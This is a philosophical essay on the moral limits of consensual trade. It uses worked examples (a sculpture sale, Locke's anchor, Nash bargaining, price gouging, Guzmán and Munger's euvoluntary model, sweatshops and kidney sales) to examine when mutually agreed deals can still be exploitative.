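# The Moral Limits of Consensual Trade: Monopoly, Coercion, Blackmail, Addictive Products and Deceptive Sales

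## What consensual trade achieves and what it assumes

Consensual trade is exchange in which every party agrees to the terms. People trade money for bread, labour for wages, or one favour for another. Economists study it as the main way people who barely know each other cooperate. Philosophers have long argued over how much the parties' agreement matters morally.

The simplest moral rule for such dealings is that a person may take or change what belongs to someone else only at a price the owner accepts. This rule mostly forbids things, such as theft, vandalism and forced sales. Under the stronger consent rule, a deal is morally acceptable if and because every party agrees to its terms. The "if" means that agreement is enough, so nobody has to check whether the price was fair or the parties were equals. The "because" means that agreement is what makes the deal acceptable. Someone who accepts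 the "if" but rejects the "because" might think agreed deals are acceptable only because they nearly always leave both sides better off, and would then have to worry about the exceptions.

People defend the consent rule with three arguments. First, people rarely agree to a trade they expect to lose by, so an agreement is good evidence that both parties expect to gain. Second, each party knows their own aims better than an official or a bystander does, so they can better judge whether the trade serves them. Third, the rule lets either party refuse and keep what they have, which gives people authority over their own things even when a forced trade would have made them richer.

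The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) follows the economist Amartya Sen in dividing defences of markets into those based on rights and those based on consequences. The arguments from gain and knowledge are about consequences, and the argument from refusal is about rights. Buyers' regret therefore counts against the arguments from gain and knowledge but not against the argument from refusal. That argument fails if someone had no real chance to refuse, even if the deal made that person richer.

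The argument from knowledge also relies more on a moral judgement than it appears to. It assumes what economists call consumer sovereignty, the idea that what people choose is good for them. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, calls this an ethical value judgement and points out that most governments reject it in some cases, since they suppress the narcotics trade and make children go to school.

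### A sculpture for sale

An example from *A Theory of Just Market Exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2019) introduces the basic terms. William has carved a sculpture that he values at $1,000 for sentimental reasons. Samantha, a collector, values it at $1,200. Nobody else wants it.

William will not sell for less than $1,000 and Samantha will not pay more than $1,200. These are their reservation prices, the lowest a seller would accept and the highest a buyer would pay. The prices in between, which both would accept over no deal, make up the bargaining range. The gains from trade are the $200 difference between the two valuations.

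It is worth being clear about where the $200 comes from. The sculpture doesn't change, and the money only moves from one pocket to another. The gain exists because the object ends up with the person who values it more. The price then decides who gets how much of that gain:

| Price | William's gain | Samantha's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | −$100 | $300 |
| $1,000 | $0 | $200 |
| $1,050 | $50 | $150 |
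| $1,100 | $100 | $100 |
| $1,200 | $200 | $0 |

Every row adds up to $200. At any price from $1,000 to $1,200, the sale is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. At $900 it isn't, because William loses. William might still agree to $900 out of kindness, and the consent rule would allow it. But Guzmán and Munger treat such deals as gifts and leave them out of their theory of market exchange.

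Gains and losses here are measured against each party's outside option, the best that party can do without a deal. William has $1,000,000 of other wealth and values the sculpture at $1,000, so William's outside option is worth $1,001,000. Samantha's is worth $1,500,000. Together they have $2,501,000 without a deal and $2,501,200 with one.

Under the consent rule, every price in the bargaining range is equally acceptable, whether $1,001 or $1,100, so long as both parties agree to it. Some people will find that fine, and others will already feel uneasy.

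The rule also doesn't help a person who cannot pay. In another of Guzmán and Munger's examples, Walter, who is penniless and starving, walks into Sandra's bakery and begs for bread. His life is worth far more than a loaf, so in one sense the possible gains are enormous, but he has nothing to give in return. Either Sandra gives the loaf away at a small loss or Walter starves, and no deal leaves both of them at least as well off. Trade moves goods towards people who will pay for them, who are often, but not always, the people who need them. If Sandra has a duty to feed Walter, it must come from something other than the ethics of trade.

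### From one deal to a whole market

A situation is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement is left to make. According to the first welfare theorem in economics, when everyone trades like this in a complete set of perfectly competitive markets, the outcome is always Pareto efficient. In the example, this means that no one like William still has a sculpture that someone like Samantha would buy at a price he would accept.

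The proof assumes that everyone starts with some goods, faces the same prices, and trades until they hold the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Suppose someone proposes to reshuffle the same goods so that one person is better off and nobody is worse off. That person's new bundle must cost more than they could afford, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they had to spend, or they could have bought it, spent the remaining money on a little more, and been better off. Together, the reshuffled goods must therefore cost more than the original goods. But they are the same goods at the same prices, so the reshuffle is impossible.

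The argument needs several conditions:

- Every buyer and seller takes the going price as fixed. Nobody has market power, the ability to move the price by trading less.
- There are no externalities, meaning effects of a deal on someone who is not party to it.
- People know the prices and know what they are buying.
- Their preferences are stable, and they choose what they prefer among the things they can afford.
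- There is always some small change that each person would welcome. (Without this, Hammond notes, the theorem guarantees only that no other outcome makes everyone better off at once.)
- Someone owns each good and can trade it without force or fraud.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem's strict conditions never hold in practice, so the theorem is probably most useful as a checklist. If a real market leaves chances for mutual gain unused, at least one condition has failed, and it makes sense to find out which.

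Even when all the theorem's assumptions hold, Pareto efficiency is a weak standard. Hammond imagines a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum needed to keep a group of slaves alive. If nothing can improve the slaves' lives without making the dictator or another slave worse off, the arrangement is Pareto efficient. Starvation can also be efficient if relieving it would make some survivor worse off. Markets alone cannot undo an injustice in who owned what at the start. The theorem therefore strongly supports the argument from gain, but it does not help determine whether anyone's share is fair.

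### Gauthier's morally free zone

The philosopher David Gauthier uses the same theorem in *No Need for Morality* (1982) to argue for the much bolder conclusion that there is no need for morality in a perfectly competitive market.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, sees morality as a constraint on self-interest, justified because everyone can end up worse off than necessary when each person simply pursues their own gain. In a perfect market, each person does as well as they can given what the others do (economists call this an equilibrium), and nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Self-interest therefore causes no avoidable loss for moral rules to prevent. Gauthier calls such a market a "morally free zone" and treats morality as arising from market failure, as part of a wider theory about what rational people would agree to.

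Efficient outcomes can be horribly unfair, as with Hammond's dictator. Gauthier anticipated this objection and added an argument about impartiality. Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island, works with whatever abilities and materials he has, nobody forces him to do anything, and he gets exactly what he produces. Gauthier claims that a perfect market extends this condition to a whole society. Nobody controls the prices, so each person faces them much as Crusoe faces the soil and the weather. Each person's income equals the value of what they add, and nobody bears the cost of a deal they didn't join. Any other outcome would have to take something from a person who had already paid its full cost. Gauthier concludes that nobody has a complaint, given where they started.

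Gauthier acknowledges that the phrase "given where they started" assumes a lot. What people bring to the market needs its own moral defence, and so does the rule against force and fraud that sustains the market. Gauthier also denies that any actual economy has reached the ideal. Scarce talent raises a further problem. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky could fill arenas that were usually half empty, and so earned far more than was needed to get Gretzky to play. Economists call the excess rent. Gauthier thinks that rent leaves the argument intact, but lists it as "unfinished business" and concedes that critics would have to challenge the argument there.

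Two features of the argument limit how far it supports the consent rule. First, it doesn't cover William and Samantha, who are one seller and one buyer with no rivals and who set the price themselves. Many real deals, from house sales to pay negotiations, look more like theirs than like trades in a perfect market.

The other is that Gauthier relies on competition, while the consent rule relies on agreement. Gauthier remarks that a person whose only choices were slavery and living alone like Crusoe might freely choose slavery and still get less out of the arrangement than they put in. A perfect market rules out such arrangements. So by Gauthier's standard, a person who chooses freely among poor alternatives can still have a real grievance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that agreement is enough.

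### Capitalist acts between consenting adults

Robert Nozick's defence of free exchange does not depend on a perfect market. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that whether a distribution of property is just depends on its history. If people acquired their property justly (subject to a proviso about taking unowned things) and then passed it on by gift or voluntary exchange, the new owners have a right to it. He argues that voluntary steps from a just starting point lead to just results, much as valid steps from true premises lead to true conclusions.

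The best-known illustration involves the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from whatever distribution of wealth the reader thinks is just, perhaps a perfectly equal one. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every home ticket, which fans drop into a special box. By the end of the season a million fans have come, and he has $250,000, far more than anyone else. If the fans had a right to their quarters and each handed one over willingly, where did the injustice come in? People who stayed at home still have everything they had before. To keep the original distribution, a society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults" or keep taking back what people had chosen to give.

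This is a strong argument against holding a society to a fixed pattern of wealth. It has gaps as support for the consent rule, and Nozick mentions some of them. He counts theft, fraud, enslavement and the use of force to shut out competitors as unjust steps. In a footnote he also considers whether a transfer might change a third party's options, but he leaves most of that discussion for later. Everyone else keeps their legitimate share, as the argument claims, but they may be able to do less with it, for example if Chamberlain uses the $250,000 to outbid them for housing.

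A trade that others may not prevent can also still be morally wrong. Nozick's argument is about justice, and mainly about when a state may interfere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick later described ethics as having several layers and held that a society may enforce only the first, respect for people's negative rights (their rights against interference). Someone could agree with all of this and still think it terrible to charge a desperate stranger a fortune for a glass of water. The consent rule is a claim about what is morally acceptable, so it goes further than Nozick needs to go.

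### Trade between people with different moral views

The consent rule suits people who want to help others as well as people who want things for themselves. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty, but he doesn't think animals matter morally and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat.

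Each of them makes a small sacrifice and gets something they think is much more valuable. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and Paul's diet now results in several hundred dollars a year going to the poor. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. The terms from the sculpture example apply here too. The default is no deal, both parties prefer some options to it, and among those are some that no other option improves on for both. Opponents can also make moral trades. If Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity, the two gifts roughly cancel out, and both may prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam.

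This connects to the welfare theorem because, to someone with Victoria's views, Paul's dinner is an externality. It matters to her, but she has no say in it. The deal gives her a say in return for something she gives up.

Moral trade requires more trust than buying vegetables does. Victoria has to believe that Paul is not eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust, and they can handle that by asking each other once a year. She also has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and contracts can't provide it. This problem hardly comes up with a greengrocer, who would never have given the vegetables away.

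Ord notes that the deal's result is better according to Victoria and Paul, which doesn't make it better according to other people or the correct moral view, if there is one. Paying people to stop doing something can also encourage them to start. Someone who cares nothing for animals might take up eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to quit. Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed that offers made things worse. That seems a little hasty, because each payer may benefit from their own deal while the general habit of paying attracts more people who want to be paid off, and no single payer has much reason to stop.

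### Five things the consent rule takes as given

Defenders of consensual trade hold that agreement makes a deal acceptable only if it is voluntary, which rules out a "yes" at gunpoint. For Guzmán and Munger, an exchange is voluntary only if the parties own what they trade and can transfer it, there is no deception, compulsion, addiction or insanity, there are no large uncompensated effects on outsiders, and nobody threatens direct harm.

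A defender of the rule must therefore choose what "consent" means. If it includes all of those conditions, the rule is fairly safe, but most of the moral difficulty lies in deciding what counts as consent. If it just means saying yes, the rule is simple but permits some dreadful deals. Either way, the three arguments apply to an agreement only if five conditions hold. William and Samantha can illustrate how each one fails.

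1. The alternatives each side has. If William needs money for an operation tomorrow and Samantha is the only buyer in town, William may accept a price he would have laughed at last week.
2. The absence of threats. If Samantha offers to leave William's workshop windows unbroken in return for the sculpture, William may agree just to get back to where he stood before Samantha walked in.
3. The parties' wants. If William has found a way to turn Samantha's interest in sculpture into a craving she wishes she didn't have, the sale gives her what she wants and leaves her worse off.
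4. The parties' beliefs. If William claims that a famous artist carved the piece, Samantha has agreed to buy something that doesn't exist.
5. The absence of outsiders who bear costs. If Samantha puts the sculpture up where it blocks a neighbour's only window, the neighbour pays part of the cost of a deal that nobody asked them about.

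## How need and alternatives set the price between two parties

William and Samantha had only $200 to bargain over. When one side badly needs a deal, the range of prices both would accept can be much wider.

The English philosopher John Locke imagined a ship that has lost all its anchors in a storm and meets another ship with an anchor to spare. Without an anchor, a sailing ship can't safely stop, and a single night near the shore could wreck it. Suppose the seller would accept as little as 100 for the spare anchor and the captain in trouble would pay up to 10,000. The gains from trade are then 9,900, and a price of 5,050 splits them equally, giving each side 4,950. But both captains would also rather trade at 101 or at 9,999 than not trade at all, so the consent rule allows any of these prices.

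A third ship then arrives, and its captain offers a spare anchor for 300. The damaged ship needs an anchor as badly as before, but its captain will no longer pay the first seller more than 300. The bargaining range shrinks to prices between 100 and 300, and an equal split gives 200. Need made the damaged ship's captain willing to pay 10,000, but the first seller could charge close to that only while there was no other seller.

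### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known answer to where in the range the price should land comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains it with the sale of a phone, and it works the same way for an anchor. Take what each side gains compared with no deal, multiply the two gains, and choose the price that makes the product largest. If both captains care equally about every extra coin, the price p should maximise

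(p − 100) × (10,000 − p)

At a price of 1,000, the product of the two gains is 900 × 9,000, or 8.1 million. It rises to 20.3 million at 3,000, peaks at about 24.5 million at 5,050, and falls to 15.8 million by 8,000. Adding the gains instead would not single out a price, because the sum is 9,900 at every price.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It leaves no way to make both parties better off. Its result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility (how much an outcome is worth to them). It gives equal gains to parties in identical positions, and removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change its result.

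The split can be unequal. Suppose the first few coins saved matter much more to the captain in trouble than later ones, so that the captain's utility grows with the square root of the gain. The seller then gets two thirds of the gains, and the price rises to 6,700. A person desperate to get at least something from a deal tends to settle for a smaller share.

The political philosopher Brian Barry defended Nash's solution by imagining that the two sides hire an arbitrator. Each would reject anyone likely to give them less than they could get by bargaining, so an arbitrator acceptable to both would have to choose something close to Nash's solution. This is a good reason to expect that solution, but it doesn't make it fair, because what people will accept depends on their circumstances. In one version of the encyclopedia's phone example, a burglar has emptied the seller's hotel room. With more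 time the phone might sell for $1,000, but the seller needs cash now, would take $100, and can find only one buyer, who would pay $200. Nash's solution is $150, a price that is partly a result of the burglary.

### When a better alternative changes the price

The price of 200 in the three-ship case assumes that the damaged ship's fallback is to buy at 300 if talks with the first seller fail, and that the two parties split the remaining gains. In other models, the offer of 300 only caps the price.

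In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers and lose a little from every delay. If they are equally patient and the offers come quickly, they settle on a price close to 5,050, which splits the gain equally. A rival seller then matters only if it charges less than 5,050. If the rival asks 6,000, the first seller can ignore it, because the captain would not switch to pay more. If the rival asks 300, the first seller has to match that price but has no reason to go lower.

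| Rival seller's price | Price if the alternative moves the split | Price if it only sets a cap |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 6,000 | 3,050 | 5,050 |
| 300 | 200 | 300 |

The models differ because they rest on different assumptions about how talks end. If a rising wind may part the ships before the captains agree, both may be left with their alternatives, so any improvement in an alternative strengthens that captain's bargaining position. If talks end only when someone decides to leave, an alternative that nobody would choose makes no difference. In that case, a second bad job offer won't raise the wage of a worker with poor options unless it beats what the first employer would have paid anyway.

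### Why an equal split can be unfair

Splitting the gains equally makes a desperate buyer pay more, which is awkward for a rule that sounds fair. If the captain would pay 100,000 for the anchor instead of 10,000, the equal-split price rises from 5,050 to 50,050, although the anchor and the seller's costs haven't changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more extreme case. A hiker lost in the desert values staying alive at $1 million and pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that costs the seller almost nothing. Many people would say the seller is exploiting the hiker, even though the hiker gets 99.9 percent of the gains. If exploitation meant taking most of the gains, the hiker would be exploiting the seller. An equal split would put the price at about $500,000. Under a standard of fairness that fits this case, the fair price can't rise with the buyer's need.

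### Aquinas and Locke on the just price

Medieval theologians called the fair price of a good its just price. The best-known discussion is by Thomas Aquinas, in *Question 77. Cheating, which is committed in buying and selling*, part of the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. Lapidus (1994) notes in *Norm, Virtue and Information* that the phrase itself is rare there. Aquinas reasons that a sale exists for the benefit of both sides, so it shouldn't burden one more than the other, and the things they exchange should be equal in worth.

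When a buyer is in great need of something, Aquinas allows the owner to charge for any loss from giving it up, even if this takes the price above what the thing is worth in itself. If the owner loses nothing by parting with it, Aquinas holds that the price must not go up, because the buyer's advantage comes from the buyer's own circumstances and nobody should sell what isn't theirs. A grateful buyer may still choose to pay extra. In the anchor case, this rule gives a price of about 100. Aquinas adds that the just price is an estimate and that small departures from it do no injustice.

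The claim that the seller contributes nothing to the buyer's advantage is doubtful. The storm explains why the captain needs an anchor, but the captain can get one only because the other ship went to the trouble of carrying a spare. If nobody could profit from carrying spares, ships might carry fewer of them.

Locke's anchor comes from a short text called "Venditio", Latin for "a sale". Sources date it to either 1661 or 1695, but 1695 is the better date. Guzmán and Munger (2013), in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*, explain that the text itself is dated '95, while 1661 comes from the words "Adversaria 1661" written inside the cover of the notebook that contains it.

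Locke takes the just price in a market with many buyers and sellers to be the market price at the place of sale. He imagines a merchant from Danzig who ships corn to two ports. The merchant sells one load for 20 shillings a bushel in Dunkirk, where there is almost a famine, and the other for 5 shillings in Ostend, twenty miles away. Locke sees no injustice in this as long as the merchant charges everyone in Dunkirk the same. He argues that if the merchant sold for less, other people would buy the corn and resell it at the full price, so the hungry would gain nothing. Merchants also risk losses on every voyage, so they would soon stop trading if they couldn't profit when prices were high.

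The resale argument is weaker than it looks, because the merchant could sell one bushel to each household, and a hungry family might well eat it rather than resell it. The argument about risk is stronger, but it justifies only enough profit to keep the merchants sailing.

Locke seems to reach the opposite conclusion about a sale at sea. The seller should charge the damaged ship what they would charge a ship that wasn't in distress, allowing for the length of the voyage, the season and the danger of sailing without a spare. So a desperate captain shouldn't pay anything extra, even though a desperate town may have to pay four times the price in the next port. As Guzmán and Munger read Locke, competition explains the difference. Everyone in Dunkirk faces the same market price, whereas a single seller at sea can charge a single buyer for that buyer's distress.

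In their later paper, Guzmán and Munger point out a problem with the anchor rule. A ship with one anchor and no spare would value a second anchor the same as the seller does, so neither would gain from a sale. The seller could reason that a ship not in distress has no claim to the anchor, treat the damaged ship the same way, and sail off. Mack (2024), in *John Locke on Just Price*, goes further, arguing that Locke's examples don't form a coherent doctrine. Mack thinks a nearly incidental line of argument in the text offers a better doctrine, which combines a "common law of traffic" with a "common law of charity" and explains when charity comes first.

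### Sidgwick and Wertheimer on missing competition

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher and economist, explained more clearly what is wrong with charging people more because they are in distress. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, he gives the example of a boatman who happens to be the only person able to save valuable works of art from being lost in a river. Sidgwick thinks it would be extortionate for the boatman to demand much more than the normal competitive price, even though only property is at stake.

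Sidgwick argues that the usual economic defence of self-interest, in which sellers are supposed to sell where people need their goods most, assumes competition. With many sellers, a high price moves goods to the people who value them most, and no seller can charge much more than is needed to do this. Without competition, the boatman can charge far more, and the defence no longer applies.

Sidgwick makes an exception for sellers who face no competition because they had the foresight to prepare, since everyone benefits from such foresight. He also thinks it is generally fair for one class to gain through competition from another's bad position, if the cause was gradual and not a sudden, unforeseeable disaster. If an industry declines, for example, falling wages encourage workers to leave it. For Sidgwick, employers who pay starvation wages at the market rate show a lack of benevolence more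 than a lack of justice, and rich people who know about such poverty and do nothing deserve the same criticism. He worries that blaming these employers would leave the trade to people who don't mind the blame.

In the 1990s, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer turned the idea of missing competition into a general test for exploitation. He held that a price avoids exploitation if it matches what the good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or vulnerability. He allowed that this price may still be unjust for other reasons.

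In the anchor case, Guzmán and Munger object that the hypothetical price can be too low. Suppose anchors sell for 50 in port. The seller's ship and cargo are worth 20,000, and giving up the spare anchor raises the chance of sinking from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, an expected loss of about 50. The seller needs about 100 to break even, so selling at the port price would be a gift to the buyer. Wertheimer could reply that the imaginary market should be at sea, where every seller runs the same risk, but then the test depends a lot on how someone imagines that market.

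It is also hard to say which pressures the imaginary market should leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person who pays more for a sandwich because they forgot their lunch with a drowning person who must promise $100,000 to a rescuer. Only the second deal seems unfair. The first would look worse if someone had stolen the lunch. So the test needs a view of how much pressure is too much and who is responsible for it.

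### Price rises after disasters

Price gouging means charging far more than usual for necessities in an emergency. Imagine a flooded town where a bottle of water normally costs $1. A truck driver could bring in more water if it sold for $3 a bottle, which would cover the detour and the risk to the truck. The only shop still open could get $20 a bottle from its thirstiest customers.

The consent rule treats $3 and $20 the same. Aquinas would let the driver charge for the danger and the transport but wouldn't let the shop charge more because buyers are thirsty. Sidgwick's view is similar, though a shopkeeper who had stored water for years in case of a flood might qualify for the foresight exception. Wertheimer's test gives $1 if the imaginary market has last week's supplies, and something nearer $3 if it has many sellers and today's shortage. The second reading makes more sense, because competition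 wouldn't lower the driver's costs to $1.

The best argument against laws that cap prices is that they can reduce supply. With a cap of $1, the driver stays home. A cap of $3 would work, but regulators would have to know the driver's costs, and a wrong guess could leave the town without water. Guzmán and Munger warn that such price controls may end up "starving the hungry in the name of justice". Their later theory could justify a law against gouging, since a disaster often gives local shops a temporary monopoly, but they still advise against such a law.

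If the road is closed for a week, no price will bring in more water. The high price mainly moves money from thirsty people to the shop and sends the water to whoever has cash. It also stops the first customer from buying forty bottles, but a limit of two per household would do that without favouring the rich. So the argument from supply depends on whether high prices can attract more goods in time, and the case for a temporary price cap is strongest when they can't.

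Setting a price before anyone is in distress can avoid part of this problem, as shipwreck rescues show. In *Post v. Jones* (1856), the whaling ship Richmond had run onto rocks, and the rescuing ships got its valuable whale oil on terms far better than an ordinary salvage fee. The US Supreme Court refused to uphold the deal because the Richmond had no other market and no power to bargain. In an essay for the American Institute for Economic Research, Munger warns that if rescuers expect a court to cut their pay, they may decide that a risky rescue isn't worth it, and the stranded captain can't credibly offer them more. He reports that insurers solved this by guaranteeing a rescue price in advance, when no captain knew whether they would be the rescuer or the one on the rocks. Nobody could then take advantage of another's distress, and the price could still be high enough to make the rescue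 worthwhile.

### Guzmán and Munger's model

Most people have no such agreement when they run into trouble. For these cases, Guzmán and Munger built a model of how hard the stronger side may bargain. It uses Munger's term "euvoluntary", from the Greek prefix *eu*, meaning good or true. For them, an exchange is voluntary if it meets the familiar conditions about ownership, honesty, outsiders and threats. It is euvoluntary if, in addition, neither side has extreme bargaining power over a person in dire need. They cite David Hume, who thought a badly wounded man's promise of money to a surgeon was not so different from a promise of money to a robber.

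Guzmán and Munger don't conclude that every such deal is unjust, since the stronger side can choose not to use its power. They judge when that side takes too much by comparing the two sides' outside options, w for the weaker side and s for the stronger. The disparity threshold, T(w), is the largest gap between these options that an observer considers acceptable, and it normally shrinks as the weaker side becomes worse off. If s − w is greater than T(w), the negotiation is unfair.

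Suppose w is 10, s is 100, and the observer accepts a gap of up to twice the weaker side's option. The acceptable gap is 20 and the actual gap is 90, so the negotiation is unfair. The minimum fair outside option, m, is the lowest value of w that would make the negotiation fair. It solves s − m = T(m), here 100 − m = 2m, so m is 33.3. The degree of unfairness is m − w, which is 33.3 − 10 = 23.3.

The model then gives these rules:

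- If the negotiation is fair, the two sides may agree on any split that leaves neither of them worse off, or walk away.
- If it is unfair and the gains from trade exceed the degree of unfairness, the stronger side must trade and must leave the weaker side with at least the minimum fair outside option.
- If it is unfair and there are gains, but no more than the degree of unfairness, the stronger side must trade and let the weaker side have all of them.
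- If there are no gains, trade is optional.

With gains of 50, the weaker side must therefore end up with at least 33.3, so the stronger side can keep up to 26.7 of the gains. An equal split is allowed, since it would leave the weaker side with 35. With gains of 20, the weaker side must get everything and still ends up with only 30. Guzmán and Munger don't require the stronger side to make up the difference, because they hold that nobody has a duty to trade at a loss.

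They suggest that the stronger side can follow these rules by imagining a "fictitious negotiation" in which the weaker side has a better outside option, and then bargaining as hard as it likes. If the gains are 50, the stronger side would treat the weaker side as though it could get 33.3 elsewhere. This improves on Locke's rule because it leaves room for haggling in all but the worst cases.

The model doesn't choose the threshold. The table shows what three observers would demand for the weaker side in the same two deals:

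| Gap the observer accepts | Weaker side's minimum with gains of 50 | Weaker side's minimum with gains of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 (all the gains) | 30 (all the gains) |
| Twice the weaker side's option | 33.3 | 30 (all the gains) |
| Any gap at all | 10 (none of the gains) | 10 (none of the gains) |

A strict egalitarian and a strict libertarian can both use the model and disagree about nearly every deal. Guzmán and Munger accept this. They think the model is valuable for consistency, because anyone who uses it has to judge all cases by the same threshold. That is useful, but the model doesn't settle the hardest moral question, which is where the threshold should be.

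The comparison with the stronger side's position also has an odd effect. If s were 30 instead of 100, the gap would be 20, which is only just acceptable, and the seller could take all the gains from an equally desperate buyer. Perhaps a poor seller deserves more leeway than a rich one, but the buyer pays the same high price either way.

The model's restrictions don't apply in a perfectly competitive market. Each worker or customer can get the same terms elsewhere, so a particular deal brings no gains over the alternative, and the market price is just. Guzmán and Munger draw this conclusion even for sweatshop wages. But a worker with ten identical terrible job offers is still in dire need. The model doesn't account for that need because it compares offers only with each other, not with a decent standard of living.

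### Is there a duty to trade?

The most surprising of these rules is that the stronger side must trade if the weaker side asks. This seems right in the anchor case, because a captain who could have sold the anchor to a ship in danger at no overall loss, but sailed away instead, would have done something terrible.

It seems much less right in another of Guzmán and Munger's own examples. A wealthy woman with kidney failure could buy a kidney from a peasant whose family is starving, but her husband is a compatible donor and has offered her one of his. If there are gains from trade and the gap between the woman's and the peasant's outside options is too large, the rules require her to buy the peasant's kidney if he asks her to. Guzmán and Munger use this case to introduce the conflict their theory should settle, and they take for granted there that she has the right to accept her husband's kidney,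 a right their rules take away.

The duty also depends on whether the person in need can pay. Sandra must sell a loaf to Walter, the starving man in the bakery, if he has just enough money to cover its cost, but if he is a cent short, she owes him nothing as a seller and only a duty of charity could require her to help him. But a duty of charity, if it exists, would also explain why the captain must not sail away, whether or not the other ship could pay. It wouldn't require anyone to buy a kidney, since the woman could help the family in some other way.

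A duty to sell on good terms might also make people careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for theories that require people to restrain themselves when others are vulnerable. A captain who can count on buying an anchor at cost has less reason to carry a spare, so more careful ships end up carrying spares for the others. One possible answer is to make sellers owe this duty only to buyers who aren't responsible for their own trouble, but that is hard to check in a storm.

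Guzmán and Munger need the duty to trade because, if the stronger side were free to refuse, a defender of hard bargaining could use the non-worseness claim. On that claim, a deal that both sides prefer to no deal can't be more wrong than a permissible refusal. Anyone who thinks the woman may turn the peasant away, but may not pay him a pittance for his kidney, needs another answer to it.

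## Whether a deal that benefits both sides can still wrong one of them

Suppose the patient in Guzmán and Munger's kidney example would pay up to $50,000 to spare her husband the operation, and the starving peasant would accept as little as $1,000. She offers $1,100 and he agrees. Many people would call this exploitation, meaning that she takes unfair advantage of him even though he gains. The non-worseness claim supports an argument that she does nothing wrong:

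1. She may turn the peasant away and accept her husband's kidney.
2. The sale leaves both her and the peasant better off than no sale, both agree to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. If someone may refuse a deal, then making the deal can't be more wrong than refusing, as long as both sides agree to it and gain from it and nobody else loses. (This is the non-worseness claim.)
4. So she may buy the kidney for $1,100.

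Real kidney sales may harm other poor people, but the example leaves that harm out. Guzmán and Munger think it would be paradoxical if concern for the peasant left his family to starve. Anyone who tells the patient that her offer is wrong seems to be telling her to go home, which is what the peasant least wants.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim that a deal that benefits both sides is never morally worse than no deal. The encyclopedia also notes that accepting this claim doesn't require excusing the exploiter. If selling generators at inflated prices after a disaster is no worse than staying home, perhaps the sellers are less blameworthy than they seem, or the people who stayed home are more blameworthy than they seem.

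### Why the claim protects sweatshops

Sweatshops are workplaces, often in poor countries, with low pay, long hours and unsafe conditions. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, imagines two American electronics firms. Apple uses sweatshops in China and pays the market wage, while Mapple uses highly automated factories in California. Apple's workers prefer their jobs to the alternatives, and Mapple has done nothing for them, yet people condemn Apple and praise Mapple. If Mapple did nothing wrong by staying in California, it's hard to see what Apple did wrong by hiring people who wanted the work.

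Barnes (2013) notes in *Exploitation as a Path to Development* that people who defend sweatshops by pointing to the workers' choice and their lack of other income are relying on the non-worseness claim. It is the best defence available because a defender can use it while admitting that the wages are miserable, that the company could easily pay more and that the workers had no decent alternative. The worse the alternatives are, the more the job helps. But the claim covers only what the workers agreed to, so it doesn't justify hiding dangers from them or cheating them out of their pay.

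### Horton on refusing to help

One way to resist the argument is to deny that refusing is permissible. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, asks whether people should leave others to suffer rather than exploit them. Muñoz describes Horton's main case in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Bob needs $1,000 for a procedure to save his eyesight. A stranger will pay only if Bob works in the stranger's sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, with no breaks. Bob would rather do that than go blind.

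Horton argues that it would be wrong for the stranger to keep the money and walk away. Bob's labour is worth far more than $1,000 to the stranger, who could shorten the hours and improve the conditions until the deal only broke even. That would save Bob's sight at no net cost to the stranger, and Horton holds that it is wrong not to prevent a serious harm when doing so requires no sacrifice from anyone and breaks no other moral rule. He therefore concludes that exploiting Bob and ignoring him are both wrong, and that ignoring him is worse.

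This lets Horton condemn the sweatshop without praising the people who do nothing. But it is demanding, because Mapple may also have done something wrong if it could have broken even while employing poor people on decent terms. The patient may also have to buy the peasant's kidney, since at $50,000 she would be exactly as well off as with her husband's.

Muñoz objects that a break-even deal isn't always available. Suppose the law allows the stranger only to keep the money, give it away or exploit Bob. Giving it away costs $1,000, so keeping it seems permissible again, yet exploiting Bob still seems wrong. Muñoz's real-world example is Hong Kong, where many foreign domestic workers work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave if they quit and don't find a new employer within two weeks. The government probably doesn't know which better terms would cost Hong Kong nothing. The objection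 works for that kind of policy, but it matters less for ordinary wages, because an employer can usually pay a little more or ask for an hour less work.

### Duties that begin with the deal

Other critics accept that people may refuse to deal but think that dealing creates new duties. Wertheimer, who gave the non-worseness claim its name, pointed out that a man doesn't have to marry but must treat his wife fairly if he does. Treating her unfairly would be wrong even if she preferred an unfair marriage to none. Benjamin Powell and Matt Zwolinski, who defend sweatshops, can accept this about marriage and still deny that hiring someone creates a similar duty.

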